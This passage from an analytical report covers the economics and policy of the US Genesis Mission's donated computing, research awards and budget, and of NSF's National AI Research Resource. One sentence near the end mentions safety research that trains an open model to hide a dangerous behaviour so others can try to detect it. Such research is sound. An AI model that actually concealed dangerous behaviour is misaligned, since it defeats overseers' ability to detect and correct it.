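Supporters of the donations can reply that no single company controls the supply. A researcher could write code with Codex, predict a protein's shape with Google's AlphaFold 3 and run a simulation on Azure. Because the donors compete, they also have a reason to make their products easy to adopt, including for teams that started with a competitor's. Having several donors protects researchers best if each team has access to more than one donor's products. A laboratory that gets mainly Microsoft credits, or mainly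 Google's, could still end up with only one supplier even though the mission has many.

If DOE enforces its promise of "architecture-agnostic" products, scientists should also be able to move Genesis software from Nvidia's chips to AMD's. The promise does less to prevent other kinds of lock-in, because a program that runs equally well on any chip may still depend on one company's language model or cloud database. The promise also covers only what partners produce for the mission, not scientists' habits or training.

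AWS similarly argues that the mission's fields need different AI capabilities and that researchers should have a choice of models. But it proposes to offer that choice through its own cloud, so a laboratory could change models while remaining an AWS customer.

The strongest argument for accepting donations is that the government has not paid for an alternative. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and Gil said in November that funding still limited the mission. The roughly 15 agencies in the mission have committed more than $5 billion, but that money also covers research awards, data and facilities. Without the donated credits, many scientists would have less computing power and no access to the best models.

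A laboratory can accept a donation and still reduce the risk. It could require teams to keep their data in formats that other systems can read, and test one rival product before the credits expire. In the earlier example, if a team spent $20,000 on this preparation and cut its moving cost from $120,000 to $10,000, it would save $90,000 overall if it later had to move. DOE could help by making the donor agree to a renewal price at the start, when the laboratory has not yet built anything on the product and can still decline it.

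### Small firms and open-weight developers

The Genesis Mission has many small participants. An undated partner list from the U.S. Department of Energy includes more than 60 organisations, among them the materials company Niron Magnetics and Atomic Canyon, which makes AI software for the nuclear industry. Anthropic is not on the list, although it signed a memorandum in December 2025 and made a pledge the following October. The company has been in a dispute with the government over its terms of use.

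Consortium membership can help a small firm find customers and partners. DOE required large teams applying for its first Genesis research awards to include an industry partner, so a university group might find a start-up through the Consortium. Small firms may also receive donated computing. GeekWire reports that the AWS programme is open to private organisations that directly support the mission. Credits of $200,000 could pay for a start-up's experiments for a year.

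Free products from large companies can take away a small firm's customers. For example, a start-up might sell a protein-design model to laboratories for $100,000 a year, while Google is giving Genesis award winners free access to AlphaFold 3 and several other scientific models. Even if the start-up's product were better for a particular task, a laboratory manager would have to justify paying for it when a well-known alternative is free. Google can recover the cost of its donation from its other businesses, but the start-up would have no revenue if it gave its model away too.

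The donations would most affect firms that compete directly with the donated products. A small cloud provider would probably lose business, unless it offered something the large clouds do not, such as immediate access to GPUs when the large clouds have none available. A company that makes robotic laboratory equipment could benefit, because scientists with free AI models may want to run more experiments.

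Developers of open-weight models face a similar problem. Their users pay no licence fee, which is normally a major advantage over closed models, but donated access to Codex, Gemini or Claude removes much of that advantage while the credits last. The closed model may even be cheaper for a small team, because running an open model requires paying for GPUs and staff.

Some Genesis support can also help open models. Researchers can use general cloud credits to train or run them, and DOE's partner list includes Hugging Face, a US company that hosts a large public collection of open models. In 2025 Nvidia and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, began a $152 million partnership to support open models for science. Crowdfund Insider's *NSF, NVIDIA Launch $152M Partnership for Open-Source AI Models* reports that the research institute Ai2 will build the models, starting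 with uses in materials science, biology and energy. Nvidia gains from open models even when they take customers from closed ones, because it can sell GPUs to everyone who runs them.

Open-weight models may become more attractive when the donations end. A supplier can raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it, but a laboratory that has downloaded an open model can keep using it on any suitable computer. DOE's planned Genesis-Science models could give researchers that option. They would also strengthen DOE's position in negotiating renewal prices if they were good enough at scientific work for laboratories to credibly threaten to switch.

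## The first Genesis research awards and the budget behind them

DOE uses research awards to pay for scientists' time, which donated computing does not cover. In March 2026 it opened the first competition for Genesis projects, with $293.76 million to spend, and by October it had chosen 297. The awards are small by the AI industry's standards, so they affect companies mainly through the research problems and partners that DOE chooses.

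### Two sizes of award

In its call for proposals, the Department of Energy (DOE) offered two kinds of award. Phase I pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to show that AI can improve a particular piece of research, for example by making predictions more accurate or automating an experiment. After six months, DOE decides whether the project is eligible for Phase II, which pays a larger team for three years. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) put the likely size of a Phase II award at $6 million to $15 million. DOE expected only a small fraction of Phase I teams to win one, and the other projects will end.

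A team that had already shown what AI could do for its research could apply directly for Phase II. The 13 Phase II winners so far must have applied this way, because DOE chose the first Phase I teams only in July 2026. More than half of the money awarded has therefore gone to groups that had AI tools working before they applied.

Applicants had six weeks to prepare a Phase I proposal and nine weeks for Phase II. A Phase I team needed partners from at least two of three groups:

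- DOE laboratories and research facilities
- companies
- universities, non-profits and others

A Phase II team needed at least one laboratory and one company, and a university was optional. Applicants had only six weeks to find partners and agree on a plan, which favoured groups that already worked together. DOE referred applicants without partners to a matching service run by the Genesis Mission Consortium. Companies did not have to join the Consortium to win an award, but the service aimed to pair applicants with Consortium members.

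DOE did not have to fund every partner, so a company could satisfy the industry rule without receiving federal money, as long as it contributed ideas that the proposal described. This suits a large company that can lend an engineer to several projects at its own expense, while a start-up would usually need to be paid.

### How DOE judged the proposals

Reviewers from inside and outside the government scored the proposals on five criteria, which the Department of Energy listed in descending order of importance:

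1. scientific or technical merit and impact
2. methods and feasibility
3. the team, its resources and its management
4. commercial potential, for applied energy technology only
5. budget and cost-effectiveness

Under the first criterion, reviewers of basic research considered how well a project would achieve "AI advantage", roughly a measurable benefit from using AI. Under the third, they considered whether the team had adequate access to data and AI models. A team that already had a laboratory's data or a company's model could therefore score higher than one that still had to obtain them.

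A DOE official made the final choice and did not have to follow the scores exactly. The official could also consider the department's priorities, the balance among its programmes, the applicants' willingness to share results, and whether an award would strengthen partnerships between laboratories, universities and companies. None of the published criteria or factors addressed competition among AI suppliers or a team's dependence on a single supplier.

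### Who won

DOE announced 278 projects on 22 July 2026. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that they came from more than 5,000 applications, so at most 5.6% succeeded.

The success rate for teams may have been higher. DOE encouraged each institution on a team to submit its own application for its part of the project, and it is unclear whether the figure of 5,000 counts these separately. If it does, and the average team submitted two applications, about 2,500 teams competed and 11% of them won.

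The table below uses figures from the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). DOE counted each participating institution once, even if it joined several projects.

| Type of institution | Participants | Share of participants | Projects led | Share of projects led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 157 | 46% | 19 | 7% |
| Universities | 142 | 42% | 168 | 60% |
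| DOE laboratories | 16 | 5% | 87 | 31% |
| Non-profits | 13 | 4% | 4 | 1% |
| Other | 14 | 4% | 0 | 0% |

These were selections, not signed awards. DOE still had to negotiate an agreement for each project and could withdraw its offer for any reason.

In October the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, averaging $13.25 million each, and six Phase I awards. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a total of 297 projects for the first year, although the July and October figures add up to 296.

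### Why so few companies led projects

Companies were the largest group of participants but led only one project in 15. The funding rules probably explain much of this. DOE expected the companies in a project to receive a combined total of no more than about 20% of the project's budget. A company leading a project would have had to manage work done mostly by others and settle any contract disputes among the partners.

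Companies also had to pay at least 20% of their own costs for research and at least 50% for demonstrations and commercial applications. A start-up that joined a $750,000 Phase I project and got the full 20%, or $150,000, would have to add $37,500 of its own for research, or $150,000 for a demonstration. Under one of the two types of agreement DOE offered, the department pays only when the team reaches a milestone, so the partners also have to finance the work until then.

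Companies may also have led few projects because few applied to lead them. DOE's announcement does not give the number that applied, so the 7% is not evidence that reviewers preferred universities.

The sums that companies can receive are modest. If every Phase I award were worth $750,000, the awards would total about $432 million, and 20% of that is $86 million. An equal split among the 157 companies chosen in July would give each about $550,000, some of it spread over three years. The full $86 million is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

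For a small company, the project may be worth more than the payment. The company works with a laboratory's scientists, and possibly with their data, and can show customers that its product passed a demanding test. Economists should be able to measure these benefits in a few years. Thousands of applications were rejected, so they could compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, if DOE gave them the reviewers' scores.

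It is harder to tell which companies won repeatedly, because DOE's July announcement gave the number of companies but not their names. IBM is one company with several roles. It belongs to the Consortium, will lead one of the DOE projects and has offered up to $50 million of access to its quantum computers over five years, according to GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. Scientists who learn to use those machines could become paying customers, so the offer may be worth more to IBM than the award.

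The same national laboratories take part in many of the projects. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads 16 and contributes to 26 others (PNNL, 2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory leads seven and has joined 30 more (*Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects*, 2026). A company that works closely with one of these laboratories therefore has contacts on dozens of projects, which could help it find partners for the next competition.

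AI suppliers can also benefit without joining any project. A company whose model is on the Genesis Platform could reach hundreds of winning teams, while a materials company that joined one project would reach only its partners on that project.

### How the choice of problems favours some firms

DOE divided the call into 21 topics, each with several narrower "focus areas". Most of the topics came from the mission's list of national challenges, and the rest covered the Platform's needs. Every application had to fit a focus area, so DOE decided which technologies could compete before any reviewer read a proposal.

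One focus area covers AI agents that can run automated chemistry laboratories and work with digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine or process, usually updated with measurements from the real one. Companies that sell laboratory robots, sensors or simulation software are well suited to this area.

The wording can also determine who leads. For a focus area on digitising industrial processes, DOE strongly encouraged applicants to include an industrial partner. For another, on manufacturing energy materials such as those in fuel cells, it expected its own laboratories to lead and do most of the work.

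The projects cover many sciences, but many involve energy and its supply chains. DOE's July announcement mentioned nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and commercial fusion. PNNL's projects include work on the electric grid, nuclear plants and geothermal energy. MIT has projects on rare earth elements, fusion plasmas, the magnets in fusion reactors and the design of rotating blades. The following table shows some of the Phase II projects from October and the industries that could benefit if the projects succeed.

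| Project leader | Aim | Industry that could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Build a digital twin of the company's SPARC fusion device | Fusion energy |
| University of California, Irvine | Map and manage deep underground reservoirs | Geothermal energy |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Extract rare earth elements more efficiently | Mining and refining |
| University of California San Diego | Make a database of RNA structures five times larger | Agricultural and industrial biotechnology |
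| University of Washington | Design new enzymes | Chemicals and biotechnology |
| Fermilab | Design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold | Space and specialised electronics |
| Harvard University | Correct errors in quantum computers | Quantum computing |

Which firms benefit depends partly on how widely the results spread. A larger RNA database could help biotechnology companies generally if the San Diego team publishes it. A digital twin of SPARC will mainly help Commonwealth Fusion Systems, because other fusion companies are building different machines. Those companies might still learn from the methods used to build it.

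The projects DOE described in its October announcement apply AI to particular scientific problems, although the announcement used the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout. None of the projects appears intended to develop a general-purpose frontier model.

The awards are also too small to train a frontier model. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, $750,000 buys 250,000 GPU-hours. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, that is less than 0.1% of the computation used to train Grok 4. The entire $293.76 million would buy about 28% of that computation. Teams can also apply for time on DOE's supercomputers, but they share those machines with many other users.

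DOE wants advanced models for science. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the mission's director, named the creation of frontier models tailored to science as one measure of its progress. DOE is developing these models mainly through projects other than the research awards, such as ModCon and the planned Genesis-Science models. The awards could supply the models with data and difficult test problems.

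DOE plans to update the topics for a second competition in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Companies therefore have a strong reason to propose problems that suit their products. Some of these proposals will be valuable, because a reactor company knows which delays cost it most. But companies already in the Consortium's working groups are better placed to make them than companies outside.

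### Prometheus, the largest award

Prometheus, a nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory, received $60 million over three years, four times the top of DOE's estimated range for Phase II. It was the only Phase II award announced in July, according to Strategic Partnerships' *UT Austin lands five federal Genesis Mission AI awards*. The project aims to halve the development time and operating costs of reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

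The team plans to use AI at every stage, from designing and licensing a reactor to manufacturing and running it. Eight researchers from the University of Texas at Austin will contribute expertise in AI and reactor digital twins. Engineers could use a digital twin to try a thousand versions of a cooling system before building any. An operator could later compare the real reactor with its twin to find a failing pump early.

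Most of the money comes from outside the government. The Next Web reports that the team raised more than $200 million in cost share from industry and another $30 million in private capital. DOE's $60 million is therefore about a fifth of the total. Federal cost-share rules generally allow contributions such as staff time and equipment, so much of the $200 million may not be cash.

If DOE applied its 20% guideline, the companies in Prometheus would receive at most $12 million from the award, far less than they are contributing. They presumably expect to gain more from the results. A reactor company could save hundreds of millions of dollars by finishing a plant several years earlier, and it would have a large advantage if its competitors could not use the same tools.

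Such an advantage could be fair if the companies paid for most of the work, although Prometheus also uses a national laboratory's expertise, which taxpayers have funded for decades. The public would probably gain most if all reactor developers could license the tools on similar terms, because cheaper nuclear power depends on the whole industry. But the partners might contribute less if they knew rivals would get the same access.

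Prometheus could change which companies lead in nuclear energy, but it is unlikely to change which lead in AI. An AI supplier in the project would gain experience with reactor design and licensing, which is a valuable specialty but has few customers.

### What the $5 billion covers

On the day DOE announced the 278 projects, the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. Some reports combined the two announcements. Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation policy organisation SSTI, described the winners as sharing up to $5 billion, and The Next Web also linked the sum to the 278 projects.

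The $5 billion is the total of commitments by more than 15 federal agencies, and it includes datasets and facilities as well as research awards. Divided among the 278 projects, it would average $18 million each, at least 24 times the size of a Phase I award. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* correctly gives the available research funding as $293 million. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that Gil announced over $250 million from DOE's budget for the awards.

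Skinner and GovCon Wire also list some commitments from other agencies. The Defense Department expects to provide over $200 million in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. The National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to spend about $400 million on 20 automated laboratories, $83 million on data centres for research, and up to $100 million on datasets for AI. With DOE's awards, these items come to about $2.4 billion, just under half of the total.

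The largest item was the Defense Department's planned $1.3 billion for 2027, a year whose budget Congress had not yet passed. Much of the rest may not be additional money for science. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

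The main Genesis figures therefore measure quite different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $293.76 million | DOE money for the first research competition, from 2026 and earlier budgets | Available |
| $219 million | The 13 Phase II awards, over three years | Later years depend on Congress |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies | Partly dependent on future budgets |
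| $2.5 billion | Companies' pledges of computing, models and other support | Pledged, over different periods |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for DOE's AI and quantum office for 2027 | Rejected by both chambers |
| About $467.8 million | Senate draft ceiling for Genesis work in three DOE offices in 2027 | Not passed |

DOE had $293.76 million available, which appears to be less than the full cost of the awards but would cover the first year if DOE pays for the Phase II projects in three equal yearly instalments. The Phase I awards total between $142 million and $213 million and the Phase II awards total $219 million, so the full cost is $361 million to $432 million. With instalments, Phase II would need $73 million in the first year, bringing that year's cost to between $215 million and $286 million. Congress would have to provide the other $146 million later.

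### The fight over the 2027 budget

DOE created an office for AI and quantum research in a November 2025 reorganisation and put it under Gil (McKenzie 2025, *FYI science policy briefs*). The White House then asked Congress for $1.2 billion to fund the office in 2027, but both chambers rejected the request.

In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that capped Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, according to Wilkinson, or 39% of what the White House had requested for one office. The two figures cover different work, so the cut may be larger or smaller than it looks.

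As of late November, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission. A temporary law was funding DOE at 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December. The department's annual funding will lapse then unless Congress passes a full budget or another extension.

Existing plans could use up much of the Senate's $467.8 million. The second year of the current Phase II projects will cost about $73 million. If one in ten Phase I teams advances and wins an average-sized award, the new projects will cost another $124 million a year. That would leave about $271 million for the Platform, the second competition and everything else. DOE could spend less on the new projects by promoting fewer teams or making the awards smaller.

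An uncertain budget is hardest on small companies. A start-up that has hired four engineers for a Phase II project may have to lay them off if DOE's payment arrives six months late, while IBM could wait. The uncertainty also weakens DOE's position in negotiations with its donors, because DOE will find it harder to refuse their conditions if it cannot afford to buy computing itself. The donor companies have pledged more than five times the Senate's annual ceiling, although the pledges run for several years and the companies may have valued them at list price.

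Gil told Wilkinson that he was pressing Congress for more money and that the mission could not succeed on the scale he wanted "without Congress making it their own".

### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Critics say DOE is paying for Genesis by spending less on ordinary science. Granted AI, which sells software to grant applicants, argues in *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* that the mission has no new appropriations and draws on the existing budget of DOE's Office of Science, the country's main funder of physics research. This overstates the case, because Congress provided $150 million in the July 2025 tax and spending law and five other DOE offices took part in the research call.

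Even IFP, which supports the mission, says that most of the money for the Platform and the research call comes from DOE's regular annual budget, including funds that the Office of Science had used for existing work. The $293.76 million call equals about 3.7% of the Office of Science's annual budget of about $8 billion. Adding the $320 million that DOE had already awarded for the Platform brings the share to 7.7%, though some of the money came from elsewhere.

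In a November interview, Gil denied reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). His case for more money from Congress also partly answers the critics, because extra funding would let the mission grow without taking from other programmes.

The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as diversion. Suppose a chemist who would have received an ordinary DOE grant wins a Genesis award instead and studies the same catalysts with AI. The money stays in chemistry, but a Phase I award lasts nine months and requires the chemist to show a benefit from AI. An ordinary grant might have paid for three years of slower experiments. A chemist whose work does not need AI could lose the chance of funding.

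$293.76 million could pay for about 490 ordinary projects costing $200,000 a year for three years, but DOE might otherwise have spent the money on equipment or large laboratory programmes. Comparing the number and success rate of ordinary grants in the same offices before and after the mission began would give better evidence of whether it displaced such projects.

The charge is stronger when budgets are shrinking, because each new Genesis award then deepens the cuts to other research, whereas Genesis can grow without reducing other research if total funding rises. In April, Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that agencies leading the government's AI work faced significant cuts. At the July hearing, members of Congress questioned Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants.

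A shift towards AI also changes which companies sell to scientists. A laboratory that replaces part of its experimental work with AI may buy fewer chemicals and more computing. Cloud companies and model developers would gain customers even if none of them won an award.

### "Science: A New Golden Age" and future funding

The White House wants to extend this shift well beyond Genesis. In July 2026 Kratsios gave President Trump a report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, recommending that federal research money move away from universities as institutions and towards AI-powered research systems and individual scientists. The Next Web reports that agencies with at least $3 billion in research authority had 90 days to submit plans for carrying it out. DOE is well above that threshold.

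Shifting existing federal research spending to AI systems could affect companies more than the Genesis awards do. The federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research, so moving 1% of it would provide $2 billion a year, nearly seven times the value of the first Genesis competition.

The Genesis awards match only part of the plan. They pay for AI, but universities lead 60% of the July projects, and applicants had to form teams and choose from DOE's list of problems. One of the report's models is a National Institutes of Health award that gives a scientist up to $700,000 a year for five years without requiring a detailed experimental plan. Scientists with that freedom could choose their own problems and AI suppliers. That would weaken DOE's influence over which technologies succeed, although many scientists might still choose the best-known products.

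Separately, Kovac reports that draft rules from the White House budget office would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, decide which proposals receive federal grants. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised the idea. Kratsios defended the changes by saying fewer proposals now aim for groundbreaking results, but he promised that NSF awards would still depend on merit.

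If the rules take effect, companies would have more reason to lobby officials about individual projects. DOE officials already have some discretion over Genesis awards, but they choose after outside experts have scored the proposals. The scores make it harder to favour a company with a weak proposal, because officials would have to pass over proposals with higher scores.

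## The National AI Research Resource and access for university researchers

DOE gave its Genesis awards to teams whose work fitted its own list of problems. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an older programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and AI models for projects they choose themselves. Its supporters see it as a way to keep universities and small companies in a field that a few large firms dominate.

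Most academic AI researchers have very little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of these researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released that year, and Epoch AI found none that came from academia.

### From a task force to an operations centre

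Congress asked for a plan for the resource in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NSF and the White House science office set up a task force in June 2021, with 12 experts drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. The members that NSF lists include Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Andrew Moore, who then managed Google Cloud's AI business.

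The task force published its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, with a new $750 million investment every two years to keep them up to date. An organisation outside the government would run NAIRR for $55 million to $65 million a year.

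Congress did not provide that money, so NSF started much smaller. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a pilot, and NSF launched one in January 2024 with existing public machines and donations. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists several supercomputers that NSF already supported, including Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2. DOE offered time on Summit, which it retired later that year. In all, 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations joined the pilot.

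President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot continued and the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed it that July. In September 2025 NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which invited bids to run a permanent version. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), a month before the deadline for full bids, but NSF kept it running in the meantime.

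On 1 September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, in partnership with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to run the resource's new operations centre. The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The centre will run a single website for users, coordinate the suppliers, and provide training and support. It cannot spend the award on research or on buying computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. At $7 million a year, the award is about an eighth of the task force's lowest estimate of the annual running cost.

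### The CREATE AI Act and the budget

NSF now calls NAIRR a sustained national capability, but Congress had not put it into law by mid-September 2026. The CREATE AI Act would do so. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024, when Axios (2024) described NAIRR as meant to increase competition. That bill lapsed when the session ended that year.

Members of both parties introduced the current House bill on 26 March 2025 (LegiScan, *US HB2385*), and two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own version on 29 April 2026. The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0 in June. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) also has a section on NAIRR, so Congress could pass the idea as part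 of a larger law.

Passing the CREATE AI Act would not guarantee much money. The text put before the committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), authorises no specific sum. It also would not require NSF's director to establish NAIRR unless the director first judged the pilot a success.

For the 2026 fiscal year, a House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot and a Senate committee proposed $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' summaries of the two bills. The Senate figure is about 7% of the $433 million a year that the task force's plan would have cost on average. President Trump signed the final spending law on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The law gave NSF $8.75 billion in total, but it is unclear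 how much went to NAIRR.

NAIRR also depends on the rest of NSF's budget, which pays for many of the public machines. NSF's office for computing infrastructure awarded $249 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to a presentation by NSF staff (2026). NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $3.96 billion in regular funding, 55% less than NSF received for 2026. AI would get $655 million of that. If Congress agreed to the cut, NAIRR could continue with fewer computers to offer.

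NSF formally joined the Genesis Mission in July 2026, but it still runs NAIRR separately from DOE's Genesis Platform. NSF's *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission* invites scientists to submit Genesis-related proposals to the agency's existing grant programmes. Winning projects may apply for resources from both NAIRR and the Genesis Platform. Bruch quotes the operations centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, as saying that the centre is aligned with Genesis.

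The connection could help a chemist who needs both university GPUs and DOE's data. But if NAIRR starts to favour the Genesis challenges, less computing may be available for research on AI itself, such as why a model gives false answers. NSF still lists interpretability, security and trust among NAIRR's main goals.

### How a researcher applies

NAIRR grants allocations and credits instead of money. An application usually goes through these steps:

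1. The applicant checks that they are eligible. NAIRR accepts US researchers and educators from universities, non-profits and government laboratories, as well as small companies with federal research funding. A large AI developer can supply NAIRR but cannot apply to it.
2. The applicant picks a resource. A biologist who wants to train a model might ask for GPUs on an NSF supercomputer, while a sociologist who studies chatbots might ask for access to a company's model.
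3. The applicant submits a short proposal. It describes the research, estimates how much computing it needs and shows that the team knows how to use it.
4. Reviewers consider whether the project suits NAIRR, whether the estimate is reasonable and whether the team is ready. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a monthly allocation cycle, which is much quicker than a normal grant competition.
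5. A successful team gets its computing time, credits or model access for a fixed period.
6. The team does its research openly. NSF publishes a short description of each project and expects the team to credit NAIRR in its papers.

The process suits researchers who already have staff. An allocation does not pay a student's salary, so a professor could win a month on 32 GPUs and have nobody to run the experiments. Grants that pay salaries have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, while the success rate fell from 26% to 19%.

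The CREATE AI Act would put similar eligibility rules into law. A small company would need federal funding to qualify, but the bill would waive the usual rule that counts a small company together with its corporate affiliates, so a start-up controlled by a large technology firm might be eligible. The bill would also exclude any organisation that operates in a "foreign country of concern", which could affect American universities with campuses in China.

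The bill would guarantee a free level of access and let NSF charge for use beyond that. The bill does not require users to publish their results, data or code. Its section on open source covers only the software that runs NAIRR. The committee amended the text before approving it, so some of these details may have changed.

### Who has used NAIRR

By September 2026 NAIRR had supported over 800 research projects, or about 25 a month since its launch. Bruch counts slightly more, about 900 research teams and educators, because the figure includes people who used NAIRR for teaching. NSF had earlier counted 6,000 students. It has not given a comparable total for the computing time it awarded, which is hard to add up across many kinds of machine, credit and software licence.

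It is also unclear how many applicants NSF turned away. Even a low rejection rate would not prove that there was enough computing, because researchers tend to ask for what they think they can get. Someone who needs 2,000 GPUs for six months will probably not apply to a programme that has never offered that many.

NAIRR has reached all 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. This count is a weak measure of how evenly NAIRR spreads computing, because a state with one project counts the same as a state with 100. Allen and Taufer give better figures for NSF's shared national computers from 2014 to 2023. Researchers at R1 universities, the category for those that do the most research, made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Their analysis of computing budgets covers 146 R1 universities, and the United States has roughly 4,000 colleges.

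Those figures mostly predate NAIRR. R1 universities would also use more than their share even under fair rules, since they employ most of the people who need supercomputers. Still, the figures suggest that open eligibility does not produce equal use. A small college may have no one who can estimate GPU-hours or move a program to a new machine. The operations centre's training could help with this more than extra chips would.

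NSF is also trying to spread access through a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, announced in August 2026. Its award for ACCESS, the older programme that shares supercomputer time with all sciences, is due to end in 2027. Allen and Taufer ask whether the new national system will still serve computing research outside AI.

### What academics can do with the computing

The table below compares several amounts of academic computing with the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. It assumes H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed and, where only a dollar value is known, a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

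| Computing | GPU-hours | Operations | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs for a year | 35,000 | 5.0 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Nvidia's minimum NAIRR allocation | 23,000 | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.007% |
| Voltage Park's whole contribution | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Nvidia's and Microsoft's cloud contributions | 14.7 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| One year of the task force's resource budget | 125 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 36% |

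A researcher with four GPUs would need about 10,000 years to train Grok 4. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research* describes Nvidia's allocation as at least four of the company's DGX nodes, each with eight GPUs, for at least a month. Voltage Park, a cloud company, joined the NAIRR pilot after its launch.

The fourth row uses the $24 million of cloud computing that Nvidia offered and Microsoft's $20 million in credits. Divided equally among 800 projects, that would give each the equivalent of about two GPUs for a year. The public supercomputers add to this, so the real average is higher. The last row is probably too high, because the task force also wanted to spend some of that budget on data and software. Even the task force's full plan would not have paid for one training run of Grok 4's size each year.

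Academics can do a lot of useful work without training a frontier model. Testing a finished model is fairly cheap. If an auditor asked a chatbot 100,000 questions, each using 2,000 tokens, and the company charged $10 per million tokens, the audit would cost $2,000. The main obstacle is access, which more GPUs would not provide. A researcher who can only send questions to a closed model cannot inspect its weights or training data.

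Academics can do safety research on open-weight models. For example, they might train a model to hide a dangerous behavior and then test whether other researchers can find it. At 16-bit precision, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it fits on four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes and needs something like the 32 GPUs in Nvidia's allocation. For this kind of work, the number of GPUs available at once can matter more than the total number of GPU-hours.

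Academics can also train small models. With Nvidia's minimum allocation, they could train a 7-billion-parameter model on almost 800 billion tokens. That is enough for many experiments on how training works, but far less than the about 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024. A university team that wants a competitive small model would usually do better to adapt an existing one.

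Academics still cannot study some safety questions on their own. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest models, or only after very expensive training, they cannot reproduce it. They have to wait for a company to publish its findings or release the weights.

### Whether open access weakens the leading firms

The competition argument for NAIRR is that if only a few companies can afford experiments, they choose the research questions, hire most of the experts and control what outsiders learn about their models. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warns against "resource consolidation in the hands of a few companies" and presents NAIRR as a way to give many more people access. When the CREATE AI Act passed its committee, Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argued that more Americans should have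 a say in AI's future.

Public access could weaken the leaders' advantage. Academics can publish techniques that a company would have kept secret. In 2022, for example, Stanford researchers published FlashAttention, which made language models run faster with less memory, and small developers could use it for free. Universities can also train engineers for companies that cannot afford to train their own. Independent tests can help a lesser-known model win customers by showing that it is better or safer than a well-known one.

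Open models would have a more direct effect on which firms lead. Start-ups could adapt the science models that Ai2 is building for NSF and Nvidia instead of training their own from scratch. The project's $152 million budget is larger than the combined value of all contributions to NAIRR that have a stated dollar value. The project will probably do more to create an alternative to closed models than hundreds of small allocations will.

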